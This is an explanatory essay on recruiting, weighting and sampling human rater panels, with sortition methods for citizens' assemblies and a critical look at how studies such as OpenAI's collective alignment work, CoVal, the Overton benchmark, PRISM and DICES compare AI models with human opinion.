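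Bogus respondents tend to say yes and to choose options near the top of a list, so their answers don't cancel out the way random errors do. Across 13 questions in Mercer's survey, an option gained 7 points on average when it was shown first. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this to 3 points.

Errors are largest in estimates of rare opinions. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3% agreed when a probability panel was asked the same question a month later. If 18% of the opt-in respondents who said they were under 30 agreed with every statement, that alone would turn 3% into 20%. On the street question, the same 18% would turn 60% into 67%. Safety studies often ask about rare answers, such as how many people would find an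 obviously dangerous reply acceptable.

Bogus respondents can also distort quotas and weights. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers look for such people and the claim qualifies them for more surveys. Giving extra weight to young adults may therefore amplify insincere answers from people who aren't young.

Screening can improve a sample, but some methods make it worse. A commercial screening service did about as well as the trap questions, although it rejected nearly half of the sample. Matching respondents to a voter register removed 64% of them, many of them genuine people who didn't want to give their name and address. The sample got worse, with the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions rising from 7% to 12%.

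Removing bogus answers can even make an estimate less accurate. Before screening, Mercer's sample put Donald Trump and Kamala Harris at 48% each in the 2024 presidential election, within 2 points of the result for both. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, although Trump had won. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, and bogus respondents had hidden this by tending to name the winner. A close match with one known figure is therefore weak evidence that a panel is sound.

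According to Pew's guide to threats to polling, opt-in polls may give results similar to those of probability polls when the question is what all adults think about a topic, such as whether they approve of the president. The street question is of this kind. Opt-in polls are much riskier for questions about young people or rare opinions.

### Answers written by AI

Raters can now also get a chatbot to answer for them. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete surveys and called such systems a potentially existential threat to online survey research. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) separate three cases: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, people who send an AI agent to complete a survey, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a survey panel. They accept that agents can complete a survey when someone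 sends them to it, but argue that nobody has shown agents going undetected for long in a well-run panel.

The available evidence suggests AI agents are rare on most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 sources, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers had chatbots take the survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all the quality measures, so ordinary attention checks won't catch them.

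*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found large differences between the seven platforms it tested. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study and built its detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A trial with 124 people could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 2%, so the cases on the better platforms may all be false alarms. The trial results and the platform differences could both become outdated quickly as agents improve.

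People who ask a chatbot for help are probably much more common. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, puts reported use at nearly one third in text-heavy crowdwork. In a pilot study described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They may not all have used a chatbot, and the paper offers the figure only as an illustration.

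Such answers distort a comparison between models and people more than random noise does, because they make the panel resemble the models. If a third of a random panel copied its answers from the 90/10 model, the expected split would be 70/30 instead of 60/40, and the model's distance from the panel would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. In general, the distance shrinks by the share of raters who copy. A third is probably too high for a yes/no question, which takes less effort to answer than to paste into a chatbot. But even if only 10% copied, the model would look a tenth closer to the public than it is.

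Panels recruited by post are less exposed to cheating with AI, mainly because it pays so little. Pew calculates that someone with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar opt-in surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel gets fewer than two surveys a month and could make about $22. Members could still use a chatbot to save effort.

### What each kind of panel justifies

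A researcher should word the conclusion to fit the way the raters entered the panel. For the street question, three different panels might support these statements:

| Panel | Wording it justifies | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sample of 1,000 adults | "We estimate that 60% of the city's adults would say yes. The model says yes about 30 points more often." | The frame, the response rate, the weights and a margin of error |
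| Opt-in panel of 1,000, weighted by age | "After weighting by age, 72% of our volunteers said yes. This estimates the city's opinion only if volunteers think like other residents of the same age." | The platform, the screening, the weights and any comparison with an outside figure |
| Convenience panel of nine | "Six of our nine raters said yes. The model said yes in 90% of runs." | How the researcher found the raters and what they were told |

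The first wording becomes doubtful if few people respond and the researcher knows little about those who didn't. The second becomes more convincing if the same panel with the same weights comes close to known figures on several related questions, such as car ownership and votes in a recent local election.

The third can't be used to estimate opinion in the city, or even among the site's members as a whole. But a convenience panel can show that an opinion exists. If three raters sincerely oppose the closure and explain why, the researcher can report that some people object and why, but not how many others agree.

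## Panels drawn by lot: what deliberative mini-publics add

People sign themselves up to crowdwork sites, but the organisers of a mini-public invite people at random and pick the members by lottery, a practice known as sortition. The members hear from experts, discuss a public question and make recommendations. The best-known kind of mini-public is the citizens' assembly. The Irish parliament set up one with 99 members in 2016. It recommended legalising abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018.

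An assembly needs the right mix of people from the start. Pollsters can weight the responses from an unbalanced sample, but as Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) point out in *No Stratification Without Representation*, there is no way to weight a person's influence on a debate.

### From invitation to panel

Organisers usually select members in two stages, as *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those willing to take part form a pool. A lottery then fills the seats from the pool under quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 random households, which included about 60,000 eligible people. About 2.9% of these people volunteered for the 110 seats.

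Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Sortition and its Principles*, names randomness, representation and equality as the principles behind sortition. The last two conflict in practice. Graduates, for example, volunteer more readily than other people, so a lottery that gave every volunteer the same chance would select too many graduates. Quotas correct this by giving people from groups underrepresented among volunteers a higher chance of selection.

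Older selection algorithms filled the seats one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such algorithm on data from ten real assemblies, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In a pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, and the lowest was at most 0.03%.

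Their replacement, LEXIMIN, works out a lottery over whole panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Suppose a panel of four must include two people under 40 and two car owners, and twelve people have volunteered. Only two kinds of panel meet the quotas:

| Volunteers | Number | Seats in panel type 1 | Seats in panel type 2 | Each person's chance under LEXIMIN |
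|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, no car | 6 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| Under 40, car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 or over, no car | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 40 or over, car | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

An algorithm that always chose a type 2 panel would meet the quotas but exclude three volunteers. LEXIMIN chooses each type half the time, which gives everyone a chance of at least 25%. If type 1 were more likely, the six young people without cars would fall below 25%, and if it were less likely, the two older people without cars would fall below it. Everyone can't have an equal chance of one in three, because the eight people without cars would fill 2.67 seats on average and the quotas allow them only two.

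In the pool of 1,727 people, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of being selected from 0.03% or less to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance with LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the average chance.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead aims to make the choice of panel as random as possible. In its simplest form, the method gives every valid panel the same chance. With the example's 81 valid panels, each older volunteer without a car would have a 22% chance of being chosen instead of 25%. But on real assembly data, the method did well at meeting representation targets that the researchers had not given it. That matters because organisers can't set a quota for every characteristic that might turn out to be relevant.

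Even a well-chosen panel can become unrepresentative when some members drop out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that this often happens on or around the first day, and proposes choosing panels that would still be representative without those members.

### Correcting for who volunteers

LEXIMIN is fair to volunteers, but people who readily volunteer still have a better chance of a seat than people who rarely do. In an earlier paper, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues tried to give everyone in the population the same chance.

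Suppose the organisers invite r of the n people in a population at random, and person i would volunteer with probability q_i. The lottery then selects each volunteer with a probability proportional to 1/q_i, so someone who had a 1% chance of volunteering is four times as likely to get a seat as someone who had a 4% chance. The values of 1/q_i for all volunteers add up to about r, so for a panel of k people the overall chance is approximately

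(r/n) × q_i × k/(q_i r) = k/n

The q_i cancels out, so everyone has about the same chance of being selected. The method works only if everyone has some chance of volunteering and the organisers send enough invitations to attract people from reluctant groups.

It also requires the values of q_i, which nobody observes. Organisers know the characteristics of the volunteers but not of those who ignored the letter. To estimate the values, Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers for Climate Assembly UK with a general population survey. They assumed that a person's chance of volunteering depends only on recorded characteristics, such as age and education, and that each characteristic multiplies the chance by a fixed factor. They estimated that highly educated, older and urban people were more likely to volunteer, and that the most reluctant type of person in the pool had a 0.78% chance of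 doing so.

With these estimates, every group's expected number of seats was within one seat of its proportional share. In a simulated population, the method also gave everyone close to the same chance of selection, while the older algorithm gave some people less than half the equal chance and others 1.3 times the equal chance. But the simulation assumed the estimated probabilities were correct, so it tested the lottery but not the accuracy of the estimates.

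The same assembly shows how the estimates can fail. The organisers also asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. People who were "not at all concerned" should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four volunteered, so no lottery could have given them their share. Their proportional share of the 60,000 people invited would be about 3,500, so roughly one in 900 of them volunteered, compared with one in 35 overall. Flanigan and colleagues left the question about climate concern out of their main analysis and said that the organisers should have invited many more people.

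On most topics, organisers don't record the opinions that lead people to volunteer. If supporters of car-free streets volunteer more readily than opponents of the same age and education, neither the correction nor weighting accounts for that difference.

### What stratifying can and cannot do

*Stratifying* a panel means dividing the population into separate groups and drawing a set number of members from each. Everyone's chance of selection stays the same, but a panel stratified by age cannot have too many young people by accident. Benadè and colleagues asked whether stratifying also makes the panel more accurate on opinions the organisers know nothing about.

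It does if the opinion is related to the groups. In the city where 90% of adults under 40 and 40% of older adults favour car-free streets, the number of supporters on a random panel of 100 has a variance of 24. If the panel always has 40 people under 40 and 60 older people, the variance is

40 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 18

This is as precise as a random panel of 133 people. But if men and women differed by only 5 points, stratifying the panel of 100 by gender would make it about as precise as a random panel of 100.3.

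Stratifying does little harm when it doesn't help. Benadè and colleagues prove that, if every group is large enough to deserve at least one seat and the organisers round the seat numbers in a particular way, stratifying multiplies the variance by at most (n − 1)/(n − k), where n is the size of the population and k the size of the panel. For a panel of 100 from a city of a million, that is an increase of at most 0.01%. They also prove that no method that gives everyone an equal chance of selection is best for every possible opinion, so organisers have to guess which characteristics matter.

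The typical gain from stratifying is small. In tests on American survey data with panels of 50, stratifying by demographic characteristics in random order usually helped about as much as adding one member. When one of the researchers designed the groups by hand, without knowing which opinions would be tested, it helped as much as adding several. Stratifying is therefore worthwhile, especially as each member of the Irish assembly cost about €10,000, but it doesn't make a panel of 50 as precise as a poll of 1,000. The proofs also assume that everyone selected takes part.

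### When a panel's choice suits the population

A panel may have to choose between options, not just estimate a percentage. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, studied how much worse a panel's choice can be than the best option for the whole population. They place people and options on an imaginary map, where a greater distance means a person likes an option less. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. The *distortion* is that option's total distance to the whole population, divided by the total distance for the population's best option, so a distortion of 1 means the panel's choice is as good as the best option.

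In the street question, if each resident is at distance 0 from the answer they prefer and 1 from the other, the total distance per 100 residents is 40 for yes and 60 for no. A panel that chooses no therefore has a distortion of 60/40 = 1.5. A random panel of nine chooses no 27% of the time, so its average distortion is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 1.5 ≈ 1.13.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove bounds for the worst possible map:

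- If the organisers pick a small panel by a fixed rule instead of a lottery, the distortion can be almost 5.
- If a lottery gives everyone the same chance, the average distortion is at most 3, even with one member and any number of options.
- If every possible panel is equally likely, the average distortion gets as close to 1 as we like as the panel grows, and the size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

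With two options, the formula in their proof guarantees an average distortion of at most 2 with 72 members and at most 1.1 with about 10,000. With ten options, about 12,000 members are enough to guarantee 1.1. These sizes may be far larger than necessary. In tests on two survey datasets, the average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew to 40 members. Those tests used demographic similarity as the distance and other people as the options, so they provide little evidence about real policy choices.

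Giving everyone an equal chance of selection doesn't by itself make a panel reliable. A lottery could pick everyone north of the river or everyone south of it, giving each resident a 50% chance. If the two sides want different things, the average distortion can approach 2, even though half the population is on the panel. A fully random draw can also produce a terrible panel by chance. Caragiannis and colleagues examine a method that reduces this risk by grouping similar people and drawing one from each group. It guarantees a distortion of at most 127 for every panel of three or more. That bound is weak, but a purely random panel has no bound that holds for every population size.

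In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) considers many questions at once, as when developers train a language model on people's preferences. The data are randomly drawn pairs of a person and a question. The aim is to find the answers that agree most often with a random person on a random question. This rate of agreement is the match score of a model that always gives the same answer to each question. For yes/no questions, following the majority in the sample comes close to the best possible score if the sample is large enough.

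The amount of data needed depends on how freely the answers can vary. If a model could answer each of 200 questions independently, it would need roughly ten times as much data as for 20 questions, or slightly more. If a few general principles determined all the answers, it would need much less. As with a poll, halving the allowed error takes about four times as much data. With three or more options per question, Qiu proves that no method can satisfy a set of natural conditions together, a result related to Arrow's theorem about voting.

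Both papers assume that the people drawn give opinions they already hold, whereas members of a mini-public are supposed to be open to changing theirs.

### Opinions before and after discussion

A poll estimates what people think now, while a mini-public shows what a cross-section of people think after they have received information and talked it over. The political scientist James Fishkin combined the two in the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject with balanced briefing material and access to experts, and answers the questionnaire again. The final answers are meant to show what the whole population would think, in Fishkin's words, "under conditions where it can really consider competing arguments".

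The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the members' final opinions can't represent the population's, because the members have changed their minds. According to *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025), Fishkin and other supporters reply that a mini-public isn't meant to represent the public's "raw" preferences. This answers the objection only if nobody presents the result as current public opinion.

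Suppose an assembly starts out 60/40 for car-free streets and ends up 45/55 after hearing from bus drivers and shopkeepers. A model that answers yes 60% of the time has a total variation distance of 0 from the first result and 0.15 from the second. Residents outside the assembly still split 60/40, so the 0.15 isn't an error in matching current opinion. A fairer test would give the model the same briefing material and check whether its answers move in the same direction.

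Discussion also invalidates the usual statistics, because once one rater has persuaded another, their answers are no longer independent evidence about the population. In the panel of nine that split 6 to 3, two different raters agree with probability 0.50. If the six persuade the three, this human baseline rises to 1.00, and the correction for small panels in the squared distance falls from 0.056 to 0. The formulas would then imply that there is no sampling noise, even though the panel still has only nine members.

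Larger assemblies don't solve this, because everyone in the room hears the same speakers. Suppose that 10% of the variance in final answers depends on which assembly a person attended. The design effect formula then gives an assembly of 100 an effective sample size of 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9 independent people. An assembly of 1,000 has an effective sample size of about 10, while ten separate assemblies of 100 have a combined one of about 92. Spada and Peixoto similarly compare an assembly to one treatment group in a medical trial that treats whole groups of people. A researcher would have to repeat the deliberation with other groups to learn what it usually leads to.

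Answers that members give privately before the first session don't have this problem, so a researcher can analyse them like a small poll, with the usual doubts about who volunteered.

### Are 40 people representative?

Spada and Peixoto argue that most mini-publics are too small to represent a population even before discussion starts. In the OECD's database, the median mini-public has 40 members, and three quarters have fewer than 78. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who first proposed such bodies, suggested about 1,000 members. If 60% of the population supports a policy, support in a random group of 40 will usually be between 45% and 75%. On the street question, a random group of 40 residents would have a 7% chance of a majority for "no" and a 6% chance of a tie.

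In *How representative is it really?*, written with Spada and Peixoto, Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, replies that good ones require 80% support for a recommendation. This rule protects well against approving, by chance, a proposal that lacks majority support. If the population were evenly divided and nobody changed their mind, at least 32 of 40 random members would support the proposal only about once in 11,000 draws. But a proposal with 60% support in the population would also pass less than 1% of the time, so the rule is a cautious way to make decisions, not a way to measure opinion. Spada and Peixoto add that it may encourage shallow agreement, and that no voting rule can remove the influence of the panel's makeup on how its members voted.

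They also reject the argument that stratification justifies groups of 70 or fewer. The results of Benadè and colleagues support this position. Even if stratification were worth four extra members on a panel of 50, it would reduce the margin of error for a 60% share only from 13.6 to 13.1 points.

Low acceptance rates may be a bigger problem than size, because a larger assembly doesn't fix them. Redman puts the average rate at about 5%, though Spada and Peixoto cite 50% for an assembly on Brexit and 88% for a deliberative poll in Japan. Redman recommends paying members more and covering costs such as transport and care. By the end of the exchange, Redman accepts that mini-publics are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". Spada and Peixoto still see a use for mini-publics, for example to include people whom existing institutions neglect or to keep organised interest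 groups from dominating a decision.

Irish voters followed the assembly's advice on abortion but later rejected an attempt to put gender-equal language into the constitution. Some commentators took the rejection as a sign that assemblies don't necessarily represent the public.

### Training a model on a panel drawn by lot

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied LEXIMIN to raters who had already given their ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries compared chatbot replies. They drew a panel from its 1,394 usable raters to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share could differ from its target by up to 10% of the target, so a group that makes up 20% of adults needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel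 that could meet all these quotas had 145 members.

They trained models in two ways. The *hard panel* method uses only the 145 panel members' preferences. The *soft panel* method uses every rater's preferences, weighted by that rater's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the lottery would have put them on the panel.

The soft panel gives more weight to people with a higher chance of selection, whereas surveys give more weight to people who had a low chance. A survey contains only the people drawn, so someone who had a low chance of selection has to represent many others who were left out. The soft panel still contains the whole pool because no draw has happened yet, and its weights reproduce the average of all the panels that the lottery might draw.

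Take again the 100 crowdwork volunteers who were too young and split 75/25 on car-free streets. A panel of 20 that matches the city needs eight younger and twelve older members:

| Age | Volunteers | Seats | Inclusion probability | Volunteers who say yes | Weighted yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70 | 8 | 0.114 | 63 | 7.2 |
| 40 and over | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 12 | 4.8 |

The weighted total is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is the city's true figure. Older volunteers have a high inclusion probability because they are scarce in the pool. Weighting the 20 panel members by the inverse of these probabilities would undo the quotas and give the pool's 75% again.

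Sana and colleagues evaluated the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on all the PRISM raters without weights, and one on 230 raters whom PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States. The hard panel came first, followed by the 230 raters, the soft panel, all raters, and the untrained starting model. The order was the same for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

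With the largest model, the hard panel's answer beat the answer of the model trained on all raters 62% of the time, and the soft panel's answer beat it 52% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. Some of the soft panel's small gain may not come from demographics, because the soft panel method also removes the extra influence that prolific raters have when a model is trained on all raters.

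The hard panel's larger gain is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average objective over all possible hard panels, so both methods target the same demographic mix. The gap must have another cause, such as the particular 145 people drawn or the effect of training repeatedly on a smaller dataset. To check whether the hard panel had simply changed the model more, they shortened its training, and the order of the results stayed the same. It would also be useful to compare the results with those from several panels of 145 raters drawn without quotas.

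*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, adds a second dataset and finds that the benefit depends on the data. The hard panel gave the best result on PRISM, but the soft panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much better data.

The hard panel also matched the US only in its demographic proportions. Of its 145 members, 56 were in PRISM's US group, 27 were from the UK, and most of the others were from elsewhere. Sana and colleagues drew on all countries so that the panel could be larger. Treating the result as American opinion requires assuming that a retired, married, Protestant woman in Leeds judges chatbot replies the same way as her counterpart in Ohio.

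## Checking what published panel studies show

A reader can check any study that compares AI with a panel of people by asking who the raters were, how they joined, how many of them judged each item, which score the researchers used, and what conclusion those facts support.

Four well-known panels make good test cases. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset of the criteria the same people used to judge chatbot replies. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* measured how many of the public's viewpoints a model's reply represents. PRISM and DICES are public datasets that a lot of later research relies on.

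| Panel | Raters | How they joined | Raters per item | Score or rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Volunteers who could read English | About 17 per prompt | Agreement between rankings |
| Overton benchmark | 1,208 in the US | Prolific volunteers, with quotas | About 60 per question | Share of viewpoints covered |
| PRISM | About 1,400 from many countries | Prolific volunteers, some with quotas | 1 per conversation | 1 to 100 for each reply |
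| DICES (smaller part) | 123 in the US | Volunteers from several ethnic groups | 123 per conversation | Safe, unsafe or unsure |

### What 80% agreement with the Model Spec means

Participants in OpenAI's study each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which good behaviour is a matter of opinion, without reading the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

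OpenAI's announcement gives no formula for agreement, and random rankings would score very differently under the possible formulas. A random ranking of four replies puts a person's favourite first 25% of the time, orders any two replies as that person did 50% of the time, and matches the whole ranking one time in 24. OpenAI probably counted pairs, since matching four-fifths of people's complete rankings would be very surprising. In that case, the ranker and a typical participant disagreed on about one of the six possible pairs.

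It also matters whether the 80% measures agreement with individual people or with a pooled ranking. If it measures agreement with individuals, and every pair of replies split people 80/20, a ranker that always sided with the majority would score exactly 80%. Two randomly chosen people would agree only 68% of the time. The announcement doesn't report how often people agreed with each other, so a reader can't tell whether 80% is close to the best possible score.

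Some of the agreement may also come from the ranking model's own idea of what people like, rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. A simple control would be to have the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, we could learn little about the Spec from the original result.

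How people joined OpenAI's panel matters more than the panel's small size relative to the world's population, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. The precision of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the population. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and everyone had to read English. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

The study did several things well. People judged concrete replies, which is easier than judging a long policy document, and explained their choices. OpenAI published the data, adopted some changes to the Spec and disclosed that it had set others aside. The evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that about 1,000 English-reading volunteers mostly preferred the replies that one model rated closest to the Spec. It doesn't show that people worldwide agree with the Spec.

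### How many people stand behind a CoVal criterion

CoVal reports the number of raters, which the original announcement left out. After Hitzig and colleagues removed low-quality material, 986 prompts remained, with an average of 16.7 participants each. With 17 randomly chosen raters, a 60% share has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Averages over hundreds of prompts are much more precise, but a claim about what people want from a reply to one prompt rests on very few raters.

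After ranking the replies, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could also write and rate their own. For a prompt about universal basic income, the criteria included citing real trials and not hinting that poorer people are lazy. When a participant wrote a criterion, no one else rated it.

The full version of CoVal keeps all usable criteria, including contradictory ones. When a reply satisfies a criterion, its score changes by

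average rating × (number of raters)^¼

The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts only twice as much as one rated by a single person, if their average ratings are the same. This keeps unusual wishes visible but also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes many criteria.

The shorter version, CoVal-core, merges similar criteria and keeps up to four compatible ones with the highest average ratings. Selecting by average is risky when the numbers of raters differ so much, because a criterion rated only by its enthusiastic author can easily average higher than one rated by 17 people.

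Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict preferences for replies that nobody had seen before. They used 140 of the prompts and recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first study. Individual raters preferred the reply with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers pooled the raters' rankings into one ranking per prompt, the full version put 75% of pairs of replies in the same order as the pooled ranking, and the core version 76%.

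Like a majority vote, pooling leaves out the people who disagreed with the crowd. The 76% measures how well CoVal predicts the crowd's overall preference, while the figure just above 60% measures how well it predicts one person's choice. OpenAI's earlier 80% might also refer to a pooled ranking. The CoVal results can't confirm this, because the new replies were rewrites of a single reply, and people's choices between similar replies are harder to predict.

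The same scores can be used to compare models. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 all scored well above 50%, and the version that most readily complied with harmful requests scored lowest. The confidence intervals come from resampling conversations but not people, so they account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of the thousand volunteers.

CoVal tests its criteria on new people and new replies, a strength few panel studies share. It is most useful for learning why people prefer one reply to another. Hitzig and colleagues caution against strong claims about how people in general would respond.

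### Ten people per viewpoint in the Overton benchmark

The Overton benchmark's *coverage* score is the fraction of people's different views on a question that a reply represents. On a question about gun control, the researchers found six views. A reply that represented only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would have a coverage of 2/6 = 0.33. The weighted score adds the two shares and gives 0.66.

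To find the viewpoints, the researchers had each participant do three things for each question:

1. Write a short statement of their own view.
2. Rate how well each of eight models' replies represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. Vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

For each question, a clustering algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, using the number of groups that separated them most clearly. A reply covers a group's viewpoint if the group's members rate the reply at least 4 on average. This design is valuable because the people who hold a view decide whether a reply represents it.

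In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, each of the 1,208 participants answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one. The paper reports that a model covering only one viewpoint on every question would score 0.169. That implies about six viewpoints per question, or about ten people per viewpoint.

The largest group, though, has 52% of the participants on average, or about 32 people, which leaves about six for each of the others. About three people hold the 5% view on gun control.

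Groups this small make the cut-off of 4 unreliable. Suppose the people who hold a certain view would rate a reply 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the view shouldn't count as covered. A random group of 32 of them would still average at least 4 about 5% of the time, and a group of six about 30% of the time. A few low ratings can also make a reply fail when it should pass.

The grouping is also based on few votes. If two people each vote on ten of 60 statements at random, on average they vote on fewer than two of the same statements. Some participants may have voted on more. The researchers checked the clusters and concluded that they reflect real differences in perspective, but another 60 people might have produced different groups.

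The eight models, which are now old, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. With six viewpoints per question, each model covered between two and two and a half of them on average. The score was only 0.687 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. That figure may be too high, because each viewpoint had eight chances to be counted as covered by luck. The study included no replies written by people, so nobody knows whether a careful human author could score close to 1.

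On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a model that covered only the largest group would have. The paper suggests that ratings in large groups may be noisier. Chance may also contribute, because a reply that doesn't deserve to pass can more easily do so in a small group, and small groups add little to the weighted score.

The differences between models are less certain than the low scores. o4-mini ranked first on the 15 political questions but last by weighted score on the 45 questions taken from PRISM. DeepSeek V3 had the best overall score but ranked last on the political questions by unweighted score.

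The researchers also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the human raters. It predicted each participant's ratings on the political questions from their written view and their ratings of the other replies, with an average error of 0.66 points. Averaging the participant's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated results, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores stayed the same. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. The human scores were close together and noisy, which explains some of the mismatch, but the result is still poor support for replacing human raters with the model.

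The participants matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Treating them as representative in other ways means assuming that Prolific members think like other Americans with the same demographics and party. With that caveat, the study is fairly good evidence that these models left many Americans' views out of their replies, but weak evidence about which model left out the fewest.

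### One rater or 123: PRISM and DICES

PRISM and DICES divided their ratings between people and items in opposite ways. PRISM recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, and nearly 1,400 of them had about 8,000 conversations in total with 21 language models. Each person chose what to talk about, saw replies from up to four models, and scored each reply from 1 to 100.

Almost every PRISM conversation therefore has only one rater. That is an efficient way to estimate an average score, but a researcher can't use it to calculate how often two people would agree about a reply. Comparing groups is difficult too. If older people gave lower scores than younger people, they might have had different tastes or asked harder questions. The Overton researchers avoided this problem by putting each of 45 PRISM questions to about 60 new people.

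PRISM includes groups of American and British participants that match census figures on some characteristics. The other participants add variety, but they aren't representative samples of their countries' populations. The 145-member panel that Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM by lottery has the same limit.

DICES consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In its smaller part, every rater judged every conversation, and a 60% share on one conversation has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 17 raters, the margin would be 23 points. This makes DICES much better than PRISM for studying how people disagree about the same item, and is why simulations of panel size use it.

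The 43,050 judgments in this part of DICES come from only 123 people. With the shares of variance assumed in the earlier example (0.1 for raters, 0.2 for items and 0.7 for the rest), they are equivalent to about 710 independent ratings. The larger part of DICES has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

DICES recruited similar numbers of people from several ethnic groups instead of matching their shares of the US population. This is sensible for comparing groups, since a panel of 123 that matched the census would have had few Asian raters. But the panel's unweighted average isn't an estimate of what American adults think. A group of 25 raters has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points on a single conversation, so group differences are easier to detect across many conversations than on one.

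### What Pew's random samples can reveal

Testing a model against a panel of volunteers can't reveal an error that the model and the volunteers share. Suppose a company offers *synthetic respondents*, which are language models prompted to answer surveys as particular people would. In its survey, 75% of them say yes to car-free streets. The members of the crowdwork site also split 75/25, so a test against them would make the synthetic survey look perfect. A random sample of the city's adults would show it to be about 15 points off.

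Pew Research Center can run this kind of test because it recruits its panel at random. In September 2026 it published a comparison of AI-generated answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that "digital twins", synthetic respondents modelled on real people, estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

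The survey company Verasight reached a similar conclusion in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* It surveyed 2,000 American adults and had a language model answer the same questions using each person's demographic traits. The model's answers failed to reproduce people's answers on both political and non-political questions.

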